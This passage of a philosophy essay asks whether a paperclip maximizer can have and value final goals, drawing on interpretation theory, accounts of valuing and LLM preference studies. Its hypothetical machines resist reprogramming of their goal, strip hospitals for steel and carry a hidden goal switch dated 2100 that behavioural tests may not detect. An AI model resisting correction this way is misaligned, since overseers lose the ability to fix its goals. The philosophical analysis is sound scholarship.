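Foot's answer is persuasive about human beings, because we know a lot about what people need, and most of us are more confident that the farm boy chose well than we are of any general theory of reasons. It is much less clear that the maximizer would be wrong about what *it* had reason to do. We are confident that it would be a catastrophe, but that is a judgment about what would happen to us, and Street can agree with it. Quinn's argument doesn't help either, because Bostrom credits the maximizer with skill at planning, not with a master virtue.

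The two theories differ most clearly about a woman and a machine that both want only paperclips. If both are fully coherent, Street has to say that both have reason to make paperclips. Foot can say that the woman has gone wrong even if the machine hasn't. Foot's verdict seems better, since the woman is ruining a human life and the machine has no such life to ruin. But because this verdict is plausible only given that the woman is human, Foot can't extend it to the machine. She can show that paperclips are a bad thing for a person to live for, which is a weaker claim than premise (3).

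Street's theory also has a gap, because she derives an agent's reasons from what it values but does not count every disposition as a value. On her theory, a machine that merely steered toward paperclips would have no more reason to make them than Radio Man has to turn on radios. She can say what reasons a maximizer would have if it valued paperclips, but she cannot assume that it does, and neither can anyone who has only seen it make paperclips.

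## How an interpreter assigns goals to an agent

An interpreter who has watched a machine make paperclips for a year still has to work out whether it wants paperclips or something else that making them brings about. Premise (1) treats a final goal as something an agent wants or values, so any limit on what an interpreter can take an agent to want would also limit what goals the agent can have. Donald Davidson and David Lewis both believed in such limits, and Lewis applied them to Anscombe's saucer of mud. But their principles count against attributing strange beliefs as well as strange desires, and an interpreter who denies that the machine wants paperclips may have to attribute very odd beliefs to it instead.

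### Davidson's principle of charity

Davidson asked how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language she doesn't know. Suppose he utters the same sentence whenever it rains. She could work out what the sentence meant if she knew what he believed about the weather, or what he believed if she knew what the sentence meant, but at first she knows neither. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), Davidson argued that she has to work out both together, and he compared her problem to one in decision theory. An observer who sees a man take a bet can't tell from the bet alone whether he likes the prize very much or just thinks he is very likely to win it.

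Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume that the speaker is mostly right by the interpreter's own standards. An interpreter who assumes that the speaker can tell when it is raining can start to guess what his sentence means. Davidson also applied the principle to what people care about. *Radical Interpretation* (Lewis 1974) quotes his recommendation to look for a theory on which a person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

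A paperclip maximizer is not a lover of the good by our standards. But Davidson also thought we can recognize a disagreement only against a background of agreement, and the maximizer agrees with us about nearly everything except what to aim at. It knows the melting point of steel and the price of wire. It also wants many of the things we want, such as electricity and undamaged equipment, though only as means. An interpreter who assumes it is right about metallurgy and arithmetic will make quick progress, and will have difficulty only when she tries to work out what its factories are for.

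### What behaviour leaves open

Lewis imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he would move in other circumstances, and that we have to derive his beliefs, his desires and the meanings of his words from those facts. He wanted to know how the physical facts make it true that Karl believes one thing and wants another, not how anyone could find this out in practice.

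Two of Lewis's six constraints matter most for goals. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does, so that no alternative had higher expected utility. The Principle of Charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to, which in our opinion is roughly what we would believe and desire in his place. Lewis did not expect Karl to share all our tastes. He suggested that a single set of basic values should yield approximately our desires when combined with our beliefs, and approximately Karl's desires when combined with his. He said "approximately" because Karl's training might have altered his basic values, for instance by teaching him to like raw eel.

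Rationalization alone leaves far too many interpretations open. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023), a defence of Lewis's theory, explains why with a simplified model that Lewis used in 1983. In this model, an interpretation pairs a probability function P, which represents the agent's beliefs about which possible world is actual, with a utility function U, which represents how much the agent values each world. Roughly, the pair fits the agent if, after receiving any evidence e, the agent would do whatever has the highest expected utility given U and P(· | e). More than one pair can fit, because a mistake about the agent's beliefs can cancel out a mistake about its desires.

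Suppose that a machine sends wire to a sealed factory and can never learn what comes out. Every other factory it knows of makes paperclips. On one interpretation, the machine is 90% confident that the sealed factory makes paperclips too, and it assigns a value of 100 to a batch of paperclips and 0 to a batch of staples. Sending the wire is then worth

(0.9 × 100) + (0.1 × 0) = 90.

On a rival interpretation, the machine is 90% confident that this one factory makes staples. It wants paperclips everywhere else, but in this factory it assigns a value of 100 to staples and 0 to paperclips. Sending the wire is again worth 90, so the machine will do the same thing. No further test could tell the two interpretations apart, because they differ only about what happens where the machine will never look.

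Lewis therefore added constraints on what an agent can believe and desire, which he sometimes called principles of humanity. Elliott distinguishes three kinds. The first concerns which basic desires are reasonable, and the second concerns which hypotheses an agent should find plausible before it has evidence. The third favours *natural* contents, roughly those that group things by real similarities. The standard example of an unnatural property is being grue. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. We should not interpret people as expecting emeralds to be grue, even if that fits everything they have done so far.

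The rival interpretation violates two of these constraints because it attributes to the machine a groundless belief about one factory and a desire that is different inside one building. Lewis's principles favour the interpretation on which the machine wants paperclips, so they help to establish the goal that the objection from intelligibility would exclude.

### Dennett's test of predictive success

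In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. We can reason from its physical make-up, reason from what its designer built it to do, or treat it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He called the last of these the intentional stance. Hardly anyone could predict a chess computer's next move from the voltages in its circuits, but we do quite well if we assume that it wants to win and can see which moves would help. According to Dennett, if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, the system has beliefs and desires in the full sense of the words.

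Dennett's interpreter also starts from something like charity, first attributing the desires that a creature ought to have, such as desires for food and survival. But she keeps an attribution only if it improves her predictions. If she predicts a machine best by supposing that it wants only paperclips, then on Dennett's view that is what it wants, even if nobody can see the point. Where two interpretations yield exactly the same predictions, as with the sealed factory, Dennett accepted that there may be no fact about which is correct. Lewis thought that the more natural interpretation was correct.

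Both accounts may seem to make having a goal too easy. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the worry that Lewis's principles add nothing substantive if anything Karl did would confirm them. We could equally say that a rock wants to stay where it is and knows how to do so. The best reply is that an interpretation has to cover what the agent would do if its evidence were different. Attributing beliefs to a rock doesn't help us predict anything, because it stays put whatever happens around it. It does help us predict a maximizer, which changes suppliers when it learns that the price of wire has gone up.

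### Four hypotheses about one machine

Suppose that a machine has spent a year turning steel wire into ordinary paperclips. An electronic counter inside it records each one. Engineers consider four hypotheses about its final goal:

- **Paperclips:** it wants as many paperclips as possible.
- **Bent wire:** it wants as much wire as possible bent into that shape.
- **Counter:** it wants its counter to show as high a number as possible.
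- **2100:** it wants as many paperclips as possible until 2100 and as many staples as possible afterwards.

All four fit what the engineers have seen. They can separate them by offering the machine choices that it has not faced before:

| Choice offered | Paperclips | Bent wire | Counter | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop work for a week in exchange for setting the counter to any number | Refuses | Refuses | Accepts | Refuses |
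| Receive 1,000 working plastic paperclips or 2,000 wire ones too soft to hold paper | Plastic | Soft wire | Whichever raises the counter more | Plastic |
| Set up a steel store, locked until 2101, to produce paperclips or staples | Paperclips | Paperclips | Whichever raises the counter more | Staples |

These predictions rely on assumptions about what the machine believes. A machine that cares only about its counter might not tamper with it if it suspects that the engineers will reset it. It would then behave just like a machine that wants paperclips. The engineers could try to convince it that nobody will interfere, but, as with the man and his bet, they would then need to know whether it believed them.

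The choice about the locked store distinguishes the two hypotheses only because the machine plans far ahead. If it never planned more than a year ahead, it would have no reason to care about the store on either hypothesis, and whether it wants staples after 2100 would make no difference to what it does now. The engineers could show it a false calendar and see whether it switches to staples. But if it checks the date against the positions of the planets and notices the trick, no test of its present behaviour will distinguish the paperclip hypothesis from the 2100 hypothesis.

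The physical facts may still distinguish them. Lewis's notion of fit covers what the machine would do if it had good evidence that the year was 2101, even if nobody can give it that evidence now. The engineers might also look inside the machine for a mechanism that will change its behaviour on that date. But a neural network's internal states are not labelled. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* considers a method that identifies a state as a belief, desire or intention by the functions it performs, and argues that the tools for finding such states face difficulties without evidence about how the system behaves in its environment.

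The principle of charity gives engineers interpreting a machine a reason to prefer the hypothesis that it wants paperclips over the hypothesis that it wants paperclips until a certain date and staples afterwards. The second desire resembles the belief that emeralds are grue, meaning green if first observed before a certain date and blue otherwise. The presumption against such a desire can be wrong, and if the engineers found the date written into the machine's instructions, they should conclude that it has the second goal.

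### What counts as a paperclip

The choice between plastic paperclips and soft wire shows that the paperclip hypothesis does not fully specify what the machine wants. People define tools such as paperclips largely by what they are for. A plastic clip of an unfamiliar shape counts as a paperclip, but a piece of wire in the familiar shape might not if it is a mile long or too soft to hold anything.

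If a paperclip must be made for holding papers, a maximizer may struggle to make any. It doesn't care about paper, and it bends wire only so that there will be more paperclips. On this definition, the planet's worth of bent wire in Bostrom's story might not include any paperclips. If a paperclip only has to be able to hold papers, the maximizer could succeed, but it would have to care about a capacity that nobody would use once there was no paper left.

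The constraints on interpretation seem to conflict here. Being steel and having a certain shape are more natural properties, in Lewis's sense, than being a piece of office equipment, which favours the bent-wire hypothesis. But a desire for things that can hold papers is closer to one we would have, which favours the paperclip hypothesis. If the machine's training never included a case that separated the two hypotheses, there may be no determinate answer. That would limit how precisely we can describe its goal, but the same limit applies to people. For example, a collector of antique chairs may never have considered whether she would want one too fragile to sit on.

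### Lewis on the saucer of mud

Lewis ruled out some basic desires. In a 1994 passage that Elliott quotes, he wrote that there is no disputing about tastes, "but still a bedrock craving for a saucer of mud would be unintelligible". He cited Anscombe, and seems to have had in mind her requirement that a want be intelligible. A bedrock craving for paperclips seems no more intelligible than one for mud.

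But Lewis described the limits as "presumptive", and in 1983 he had called the presumptions "defeasible", meaning that other considerations can override them. Elliott thinks they serve mainly to break ties between interpretations that fit equally well. On this reading, they rule out a bare desire for paperclips only if a more sensible interpretation fits the machine's behaviour about as well.

An interpreter could try to attribute a benevolent goal to a paperclip maximizer. She might suggest that it wants to help people and believes they need paperclips. If engineers show it that people have more paperclips than they can use and it keeps making them, she could say that it doubts their evidence. When it begins dismantling hospitals for the steel, she could add that it believes hospitals make people ill. Each addition preserves the assumption that the machine means well by giving it a belief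 that its evidence doesn't support, even though it reasons very well about everything else. But charity also involves attributing reasonable beliefs, and at some point the more charitable interpretation is that the machine knows what it is doing and wants paperclips.

The machine's history may also make the desire less surprising. Lewis asked which attitudes would be reasonable for someone who has lived the agent's life. If engineers trained a machine for years by rewarding it only for paperclips, an attachment to paperclips is one of the first things we should look for. The desire is then more like an acquired taste for raw eel than a craving for mud that has no explanation. The training doesn't explain what is good about paperclips, but an interpreter following Lewis can attribute the desire without knowing that.

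Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, added that we should interpret an individual as a member of its kind. His example was a mass-produced calculator, the Texas Instruments 58C, in which a certain hardware state is the state of having a particular number in register 17. If one 58C has a defect that gives the state a different role, the state still counts as having that number in the register, because that is what it is in the others. Similarly, imagine ten thousand identical machines that keep offices stocked with stationery, and one in which a fault makes the usual desire for a well-stocked office lead to building factories. On Lewis's view, that machine might still want only a well-stocked office. This wouldn't help if all ten thousand built factories, or if the machine was the only one of its kind. (When it is unclear which kind matters, or when several schemes of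 interpretation do equally well and conflict, Lewis accepted that the agent's attitudes are to that extent indeterminate.)

### A presumption or a condition on having a mind

A defender of the objection might answer that charity is more than a way of breaking ties. Davidson held that if we cannot interpret a creature as having beliefs that are largely consistent and true by our standards, we have no reason to say it has beliefs at all. If a creature must likewise love the good to have desires, a machine that seems to love only paperclips has no desires, however well that interpretation fits its behavior.

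Lewis thought that his principles partly define what beliefs and desires are, and he allowed that Karl, the person being interpreted, might turn out to have neither. But he required only that an agent's attitudes "more or less" conform to the principles, so an agent can violate any one of them and still have a mind. A man who craves a saucer of mud, but otherwise wants ordinary things like company and a good night's sleep, conforms to them quite well.

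The maximizer is a harder case than this man because it has no ordinary basic desires, so its love of paperclips can't be an exception to them. It meets the requirements on reasoning as well as any agent could but completely fails the requirement on basic desires, and Lewis never said how much weight each requirement carries. Elliott points out that Lewis said little about the principles of humanity in general, and that he expected our everyday understanding of minds to leave many unusual cases unsettled. Lewis's theory therefore doesn't rule out the maximizer's goal. At most, it could imply that there is no definite answer to whether the state behind the maximizer's behaviour is a desire.

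A stricter version of charity, on which nothing can have a mind unless it shares some of our basic values, would rule out the maximizer's beliefs as well as its goal. Davidson and Lewis assign beliefs and desires together, as parts of one explanation of what an agent does, so an interpreter who gives up the desires can't simply keep the beliefs. She would have to say that a machine that outbids every steel trader believes nothing about steel, which is harder to accept than one odd desire. Someone who separates desire from behaviour, as Smithies and Weiss do, can avoid this conclusion, but only because they rely on feelings rather than charity to say what the machine wants.

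### Preferences elicited from language models

Researchers have tried to find out whether existing AI systems have goals of their own. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues collected the choices that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, made across many scenarios and tested whether a consistent utility function could represent those choices. Suppose a model prefers a stapler to a pen, a pen to a box of paperclips, and the paperclips to the stapler. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the stapler would need a number both higher and lower than the paperclips' number.

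*Utility Engineering* also examines whether LLMs value gambles by weighting each outcome by its probability, as the maximizer did when it chose between two machines. It reports that models' preferences become more coherent as they become more capable. It concludes that value systems are emerging in LLMs, and that changing a model's surface behavior may not be enough to steer it.

*Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a later forum post about work with Yujun Zhou, tested whether preferences of this kind affect anything else the models do. The researchers first repeated the usual experiment on seven recent LLMs, in which a model repeatedly chooses between two outcomes. All seven had coherent preferences, and most were unsurprising. The models preferred saving more lives to saving fewer, and elephants to cockroaches. But they also rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from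 Western Europe, and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians.

The researchers then offered the outcomes as prizes. In one version, they asked a model to write a short essay on whether cities should replace street parking with bike lanes, and told it that a sponsor would pay to save 60 giant pandas if the essay won a competition. In other versions, they offered outcomes that the model ranked much lower. They used four kinds of writing task instead of standard tests of science, mathematics and coding, because urging the models to try harder had made no difference on those tests. A panel of three LLMs judged pairs of outputs, and the researchers counted only unanimous verdicts.

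No model wrote reliably better on any task when it stood to gain an outcome it preferred. Widening the gap in utility between the two outcomes had no clear effect either (slope 0.0040, 95% confidence interval −0.0123 to 0.0203). Models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 human lives than when the prompt put nothing at stake.

The models wrote better, however, when the prompt told them to use the greatest possible care. The researchers tracked 59 features of the texts, and 88.1% of these then moved in the direction the judges preferred. With the preferred outcomes as prizes, only 52.5% did, which is about what chance would produce. The models wrote worse overall when the prize was something they had probably learned to regard as harmful, such as funding for bioweapons research.

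One reader suggested that the models could tell the competition was fake. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes appeared in the same kind of prompt and did have an effect, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another reader asked how people would perform, but the researchers had no human comparison. This is a gap in the study, because many people who want to save pandas might write the same essay about bike lanes whether or not pandas were at stake. A third reader cited a study in which models' reported motivation matched their choices. The researchers answered that the study was about which tasks models like, and that a model may say it likes a task because it expects to do it well.

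The results still fit Lewis's approach better than a direct inference from stated preferences to desires. An interpretation has to make sense of everything an agent does, and choosing between two sentences is a very small part of it. If a model strongly wanted to save 1,000 people and believed that a better essay would help, we would expect it to write a better essay. If it doesn't, either it lacks the desire, it doesn't believe the offer, or the desire doesn't influence how well it writes. The experiment counts against treating the paired choices as evidence of a desire that moves the model to act, but it can't rule out the last two explanations.

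Philosophers who apply *interpretationism* to LLMs have been similarly cautious. On this view, a system has attitudes such as beliefs and desires if and only if attributing them to it explains its behaviour well. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) ask whether LLMs merely transmit what people have written, as photocopiers do. They argue that the photocopier view has trouble explaining how a model can use a new name to refer to something, which would be easy to explain if the model had attitudes. They stress that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have attitudes and does not require consciousness.

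Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that LLMs have internal states that represent the world, but they treat desire as a separate question. On the interpretationist account they discuss, a system's desires are the goals that its actions promote. A model whose behaviour was too disorganized to promote any goal could represent the world in detail and have no desires. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that an LLM's outputs have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that answers "I prefer the pandas" has not literally told anyone what it prefers.

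### Why coherent choices do not settle the matter

A utility function is a compact description of a pattern of choices. Elliott reports that Lewis compared the contents of mental states to the numbers we use for temperature. The numbers help us keep track of how hot things are, but a hot stove doesn't contain the number 200. In the same way, we can assign 10 to one outcome and 5 to another to describe how a model chooses between them, without knowing what makes it choose that way.

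An LLM could give consistent answers without caring about the outcomes. A clerk who fills in questionnaires for a charity by following a good rulebook will give coherent answers about elephants and cockroaches, but we can't learn from her answers how she feels about either animal. An LLM that has learned which answers people find sensible could be coherent for much the same reason. Incoherence doesn't show that someone values nothing, either. A father may make inconsistent choices about how to divide his time among his three children and still value all of them.

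The imagined maximizer would do better than these models in the essay competition. If someone promised it a million paperclips for the winning essay on bike lanes, it would write the best essay it could, and that would be good evidence that it wants paperclips. But the smoker who is trying to quit might also write a very good essay for a cigarette, even though he doesn't value smoking.

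## What valuing requires beyond wanting

The smoker who writes an excellent essay to win a cigarette wants the cigarette but doesn't value smoking. Someone could likewise say that a paperclip maximizer wants paperclips but doesn't value them. Whether that is right depends on what the smoker lacks and on what sort of maximizer we have in mind.

### Four accounts of valuing

On one view, the smoker lacks the judgment that smoking is good. Gary Watson's *Free Agency* (1975) argued that to value something is to think it good or worth pursuing, whereas desires are "mute on the question of what is good". Watson sided with Plato against Hume in holding that reason judges what is good and can itself move us to pursue it. If Plato was roughly right, reason and desire are independent sources of motivation and can conflict.

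Watson describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her bawling child in the bath, and a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. They want to do these things even though they see no value in them, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. We can't tell whether someone values a thing from his wants alone, because the same want can have different sources. One man may want to eat because he is hungry, and another because he thinks he ought to be well nourished. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and ends that he would describe, in a cool and honest moment, as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life.

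Harry Frankfurt (1971), in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, looked at what people want their own desires to be. An unwilling addict wants a drug but also wants to act on some other desire. Frankfurt called this a second-order volition, meaning a desire for a particular desire to lead to action. He called someone with no second-order volitions a "wanton". A wanton may reason very well about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires he acts on.

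Wishing to have a desire is not enough for a second-order volition. *Frankfurt's Theory*, an online introduction, describes a psychologist who wants to crave drugs so that she can understand her addicted patients, but who doesn't want to take any. In later work, such as *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt wrote more about caring. Someone who cares about a thing wants his desire for it to keep moving him, and will try to revive the desire if it begins to fade.

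In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (1999) gave a simpler formula: to value something is to desire to desire it. A thoughtful addict desires his high but doesn't desire to desire it, so he doesn't value it. Lewis distinguished valuing a thing from its being a value. On his theory, something is a value if and only if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions.

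Samuel Scheffler's "Valuing", the opening essay of *Equality and Tradition* (2010), gives the most demanding account, which has four conditions. To value a thing, a person must believe that it is valuable, be emotionally vulnerable to what happens to it, regard those emotions as fitting, and treat facts about it as reasons for action. If you value a friendship, for example, you think it is a good thing to have, and it hurts when your friend ignores you. You also think it makes sense to be hurt, and you take your friend's illness as a reason to visit. Someone who agrees that chess is a fine game but has no interest in it meets only the first condition.

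### Three versions of the maximizer

The descriptions of the paperclip maximizer so far leave its inner life open. We can fill it in in at least three ways.

*Scorer* is only a planner. It picks the plan with the highest expected number of paperclips, as in the earlier choice between two machines, and does not represent itself as having a goal.

*Keeper* plans in the same way but also has a model of itself. It predicts that it would make fewer paperclips if someone changed its goal, so it tries to prevent this. The maximizer that Bostrom described in 2003 resisted changes to its goal, so it was at least a Keeper.

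*Devotee* judges that paperclips are worthwhile, and it is distressed when they are lost.

| Account | Scorer | Keeper | Devotee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watson: judging the thing good | No. It ranks outcomes by number, not by worth. | No. It protects its ranking but does not judge it correct. | Yes, though it may be unable to defend the judgment. |
| Frankfurt: wanting the desire to move you | No. It has no desires about its desires. | Arguably. It wants this desire to move it, but only because that leads to more paperclips. | Only if it also stands behind its desire. |
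| Lewis: desiring to desire | No, for the same reason. | No, if the higher desire must be for its own sake. | Only if it wants to go on wanting paperclips for its own sake. |
| Scheffler: belief, emotion, fittingness and reasons | No. At most, it treats facts about paperclips as reasons. | No, for the same reason. | Yes, if it regards its distress as fitting. |

Scorer comes closer to meeting Watson's requirements than the table suggests. Watson defined a person's valuational system as the considerations that combine with factual beliefs and probabilities to yield judgments about what to do, all things considered. Scorer's verdict that it should run the second machine looks rather like such a judgment. But Watson also required the agent to rank outcomes by their worth. He used decision theory to explain the difference between Hume and Plato. Calculating which action is best requires an initial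 value for each outcome. On Hume's view, reason can work with any initial values, while on Plato's, reason determines what they should be. Scorer does the calculation very well but doesn't judge what the initial values should be.

The fact that Scorer's desires never conflict with its judgment also doesn't show that it cannot value paperclips. Watson pointed out that God, as people traditionally conceive of him, would never experience such a conflict, because his judgment is his only source of motivation. Nonhuman animals, as we normally think of them, don't experience it either, because they are moved only by appetite and perhaps passion. Since God has values and these animals don't, an agent with a single source of motivation may value what it pursues, depending on what the source is. Scorer's source looks more like an appetite, though Scorer feels no hunger.

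Devotee's distress needs some care. Watson noted that when an unsatisfied desire makes us suffer, the suffering gives us a reason to get rid of the desire, which we can do by satisfying it or by taking tranquilizers or cold showers. If Devotee made paperclips only to relieve its distress, it would be just as happy with a tranquilizer. Its distress has to be a response to the loss of something it cares about. It must also think the distress is fitting if it is to satisfy Scheffler. Someone who is terrified of house spiders but thinks her fear is silly does not meet that condition. (Smithies and Weiss, who think wanting itself depends on feeling, would say that only Devotee even wants paperclips.)

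All four accounts describe attitudes an agent must have toward a thing, and none sets conditions on the thing itself, so the entries in the table would stay the same if we replaced paperclips with staples or knowledge. Watson said explicitly that the content of a want does not show whether it comes from the agent's values. He and Scheffler therefore support the part of premise (2) that says to value something is to see good in it, but not the part that requires the good to be intelligible to anyone else.

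### Keeper's desire to go on wanting paperclips

Keeper would fight hard to stop anyone from changing its goal, which can look like commitment. Bostrom explains why almost any capable agent would do the same. An agent is more likely to achieve its current final goals if it keeps them, so it has an instrumental reason to prevent changes to them. He calls this goal-content integrity. It applies only to final goals, since an intelligent agent will revise its subgoals when it learns something new.

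To find out whether Keeper endorses its goal, we need a case where keeping the goal would not help produce paperclips. Suppose that Keeper will make one million paperclips if the engineers leave it alone. They offer to build two new machines that will each make 900,000 paperclips, if Keeper first lets them reprogram it to want staples. Keeper accepts because 1.8 million paperclips is more than one million. Bostrom lists other situations in which an agent might change its own final goals. It might delete part of a complicated goal because that part takes a lot of storage and is unlikely to matter, or it might adopt keeping its commitments as a final goal so that others will trust it enough to make deals.

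Keeper therefore wants to keep its desire for paperclips only as a means to more paperclips. The blog post *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* (2008) gives a good reason to think that an instrumental desire like this cannot do what Frankfurt and Lewis wanted higher-order desires to do. It describes instrumental desires as transparent, because each consists of an underlying desire and a belief about means, and gets all its force from the underlying desire.

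Suppose an unwilling addict's desire for heroin has a strength of 10 and his desire for health has a strength of 6. His desire for health makes him want to be rid of his desire for heroin, because without it he would be healthier. But his desire for heroin also makes him want to be rid of his desire for health, because it gets in the way of taking heroin. If both higher-order desires are purely instrumental, and he is sure that each change would work, the first will have a strength of 6 and the second a strength of 10. Higher-order desires of this kind only repeat the result of the original conflict, so they cannot explain why he is unwilling.

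We have strong reason to interpret Lewis's formula as requiring a higher-order desire that is not merely instrumental. If an instrumental one were enough, the addict would value heroin, since he would want to protect his craving from anything that threatened it. The psychologist would also count as valuing drugs, although she desires to desire them only to understand her patients and doesn't value them at all. We need the restriction to get these human cases right, so it is not just an ad hoc way to exclude Keeper.

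The implications of Frankfurt's account are less clear. Unlike the psychologist, Keeper wants its desire to be effective and will intervene if the desire starts to weaken, and these are the outward signs of caring. Watson would see a weakness in the account here. He objected that second-order volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders", and a person might not care which of them wins. Frankfurt had already argued that a person can identify "decisively" with a desire, after which no further question arises, but Watson found this arbitrary. Keeper makes Watson's objection more vivid, because it is as decisive as any agent could be, yet its second-order volition gives it no view about whether paperclips are worth wanting.

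A human example casts some doubt on the restriction on Lewis's formula. A woman who campaigns against malaria takes a holiday because she fears that exhaustion will make her stop caring. She wants to go on caring only because it helps her save lives. We would hardly say that she values saving lives less than a colleague who also enjoys being a caring person, and if anything her concern is purer. But her desire to keep caring is as instrumental as Keeper's, and she might well agree to become indifferent to malaria if someone offered to cure a million people in return.

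A defender of the restriction could ask how the campaigner would feel about accepting. Watson observed that when we value an activity such as eating, we often think that losing the appetite for it would mean losing something of worth. He thought this explained a eunuch's sorrow, and our discomfort at the idea of living on tasteless capsules. If the campaigner would be sorry to become indifferent, even for the sake of a million people, she wants to go on caring for its own sake. Keeper wouldn't be sorry, because by its own reckoning it gains 800,000 paperclips and loses nothing.

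But suppose she would not be sorry either. It would still seem wrong to deny that she values saving lives, because she thinks that people's lives matter. If so, her valuing what she pursues depends more on this judgment than on her higher-order desire. Keeper also wants to keep its desire, but it makes no such judgment, so this similarity does not show that it values what it pursues.

Keeper has a better defence in Michael Bratman's account of endorsement, which Shemmer (2013) adopts in *Self-Governance, Reasons and Self-Determination*. On this account, we endorse a desire when we have a policy of treating it as giving us reasons, the policy doesn't conflict with our other policies of this kind, and we treat the desire that way or are prepared to. We don't have to believe that the desire really gives us reasons. Keeper could plausibly have such a policy about its desire for paperclips, and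 it has no other policy that could conflict with this one.

Shemmer argues that a desire that gives us reasons to act also gives us a reason to keep it. If it didn't, and we had no other reason to keep it, a rational person could will the desire away, and her reason to act would disappear with it. But it is irrational to will away a reason to act when nothing counts in favour of doing so. Parfit thought that a desire clearly could not support itself like this, because a desire to suffer pain in the future would then give someone a reason to keep wanting it. Shemmer replies that most people would not endorse that desire, so it would give them no reasons at all.

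If this is right, Keeper may have a reason to keep wanting paperclips that does not depend on how many it will make, but it would ignore that reason. Suppose the two new machines would make exactly one million paperclips between them, so the engineers' offer would not change the total. Shemmer's view implies that Keeper has some reason to refuse, but Keeper would be indifferent. It endorses its desire as a guide to action, in Bratman's sense, but does not care about continuing to have it.

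We could redesign Keeper so that continuing to want paperclips was itself one of its final goals. Bostrom allows that an agent might have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming an agent motivated by compassion. *Explaining Higher-Order Desires* suggests that a higher-order desire could depend on a first-order one and still have weight of its own. On this model, Keeper would want to go on wanting paperclips for as long as it wanted them, and would give up some paperclips to keep that desire. It might reject the engineers' offer if the new machines would make only a few more paperclips than it would. But it would then have a second final goal, so it would no longer be a paperclip maximizer.

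On the restricted reading of Lewis's formula, then, a strict maximizer cannot value what it maximizes, whether that is paperclips, knowledge or happiness. This is a problem for premise (1), since these agents would have final goals without valuing them. Devotee can also satisfy Watson's and Scheffler's accounts without satisfying Lewis's, if its distress and its judgment leave it with only one final goal.

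### Devotee and the question of why paperclips are worthwhile

Devotee is the version that most plausibly values paperclips. If we ask it what is worthwhile about them, it understands the question and is willing to answer, but can only repeat that they are worth having. It might be mistaken about paperclips, its judgment might be unintelligible, or it might be in the same position as a person whose deepest attachments have no further justification.

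People who think Devotee is mistaken can point out that it does more than report what it likes. Asked whether paperclips would still be worthwhile if its engineers had made it care about staples instead, it answers yes. That answer is a claim about paperclips, and it could be false. Critics can add that Devotee treats a tool as if it mattered apart from its use, like the people Aristotle criticized for piling up money. On this view, Devotee has the right concept of worth but applies it to the wrong thing.

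Not everyone can give this answer. Nolan (2021), in *What Would Lewis Do?*, quotes Lewis's description of his own position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles" and explains that, roughly, what a person correctly calls good depends on that person's attitudes. Lewis allowed for mistakes, because his theory concerns what we would value under ideal conditions, which for him meant imagining the thing as fully as possible. Devotee could presumably imagine a planet covered in paperclips in full detail and still value them. Whether Devotee is wrong would then depend on whether "we" means human beings, in which case paperclips are not a value, or Devotee and others like it, in which case they are.

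A critic who calls Devotee mistaken also concedes that Devotee values something, because only an agent that values something can be wrong about its value. The critic has therefore given up the objection from intelligibility, at least against Devotee.

To keep the objection, a critic has to say that Devotee's judgment makes no sense. When people value songs, they can usually say what makes one better than another, and they sometimes change their minds after listening again. Devotee can tell us whether something is a paperclip and how many there are, but not what makes paperclips good. Its use of "worthwhile" seems connected only to its own efforts to make more. Anscombe and Boswell would ask what specific good it has in mind, and it has no answer.

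*Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes a similar demand of Watson. If the values he describes are really rational, we should be able to give persuasive reasons for holding them and for ranking them above our desires. Otherwise he has only moved an infinite regress from desires to values. Devotee can't give any such reasons, so its "judgment" may be only a strong desire accompanied by a sentence, in which case the table overstated what Devotee has. Watson's wording gives this some support, since he spoke of a *defensible* life and of principles we are willing to defend.

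But the demand for reasons may exclude too much. If we ask a mother why she loves her son, she may mention his jokes, but she wouldn't transfer her love to a funnier child. Frankfurt thought his children were valuable to him because he loved them. He denied that his love was a response to some value he had noticed in them that was independent of it. Shemmer reports that John Rawls saw nothing irrational in planning a life around a desire to count blades of grass. If people can care deeply about something without being able to justify it, we need some other reason to deny that Devotee values paperclips.

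Watson also gives a reason to distrust our bafflement at Devotee. He thought that a being with no sexual desires could not fully understand the value that most of us place on sex, and would find it "perfectly grotesque". Similarly, someone who has never craved tobacco cannot understand why anyone would finish a fine meal by inhaling the fumes of a burning weed. We may be in the same position with Devotee. Watson, much like McDowell, also held that nobody can step back from all of their values at once, so telling Devotee to reconsider would do no good.

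The comparison with love is imperfect. A mother would not exchange her son for two other children, but Devotee would gladly melt down one large paperclip to make two small ones. Its distress must depend on the total number of paperclips if it is to remain a maximizer. Someone who wants as many species as possible to survive is more like Devotee in this respect, but she can say what is good about a species surviving. Love needs no justification partly because nearly everyone knows what it is to love someone. The comparison shows that a person can value something she cannot justify, but not that she can do so when nobody else sees any point in it.

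Even so, it is a better guide to whether Devotee values paperclips than either of the other answers. We normally still credit people with values when they run out of reasons. The remaining objection is that we cannot see the point of what Devotee cares about, but none of the four accounts makes valuing depend on our seeing it. If a critic added a fifth condition, that someone else must be able to see the point, Devotee could begin to value paperclips without changing at all, as soon as somebody built another machine like it.

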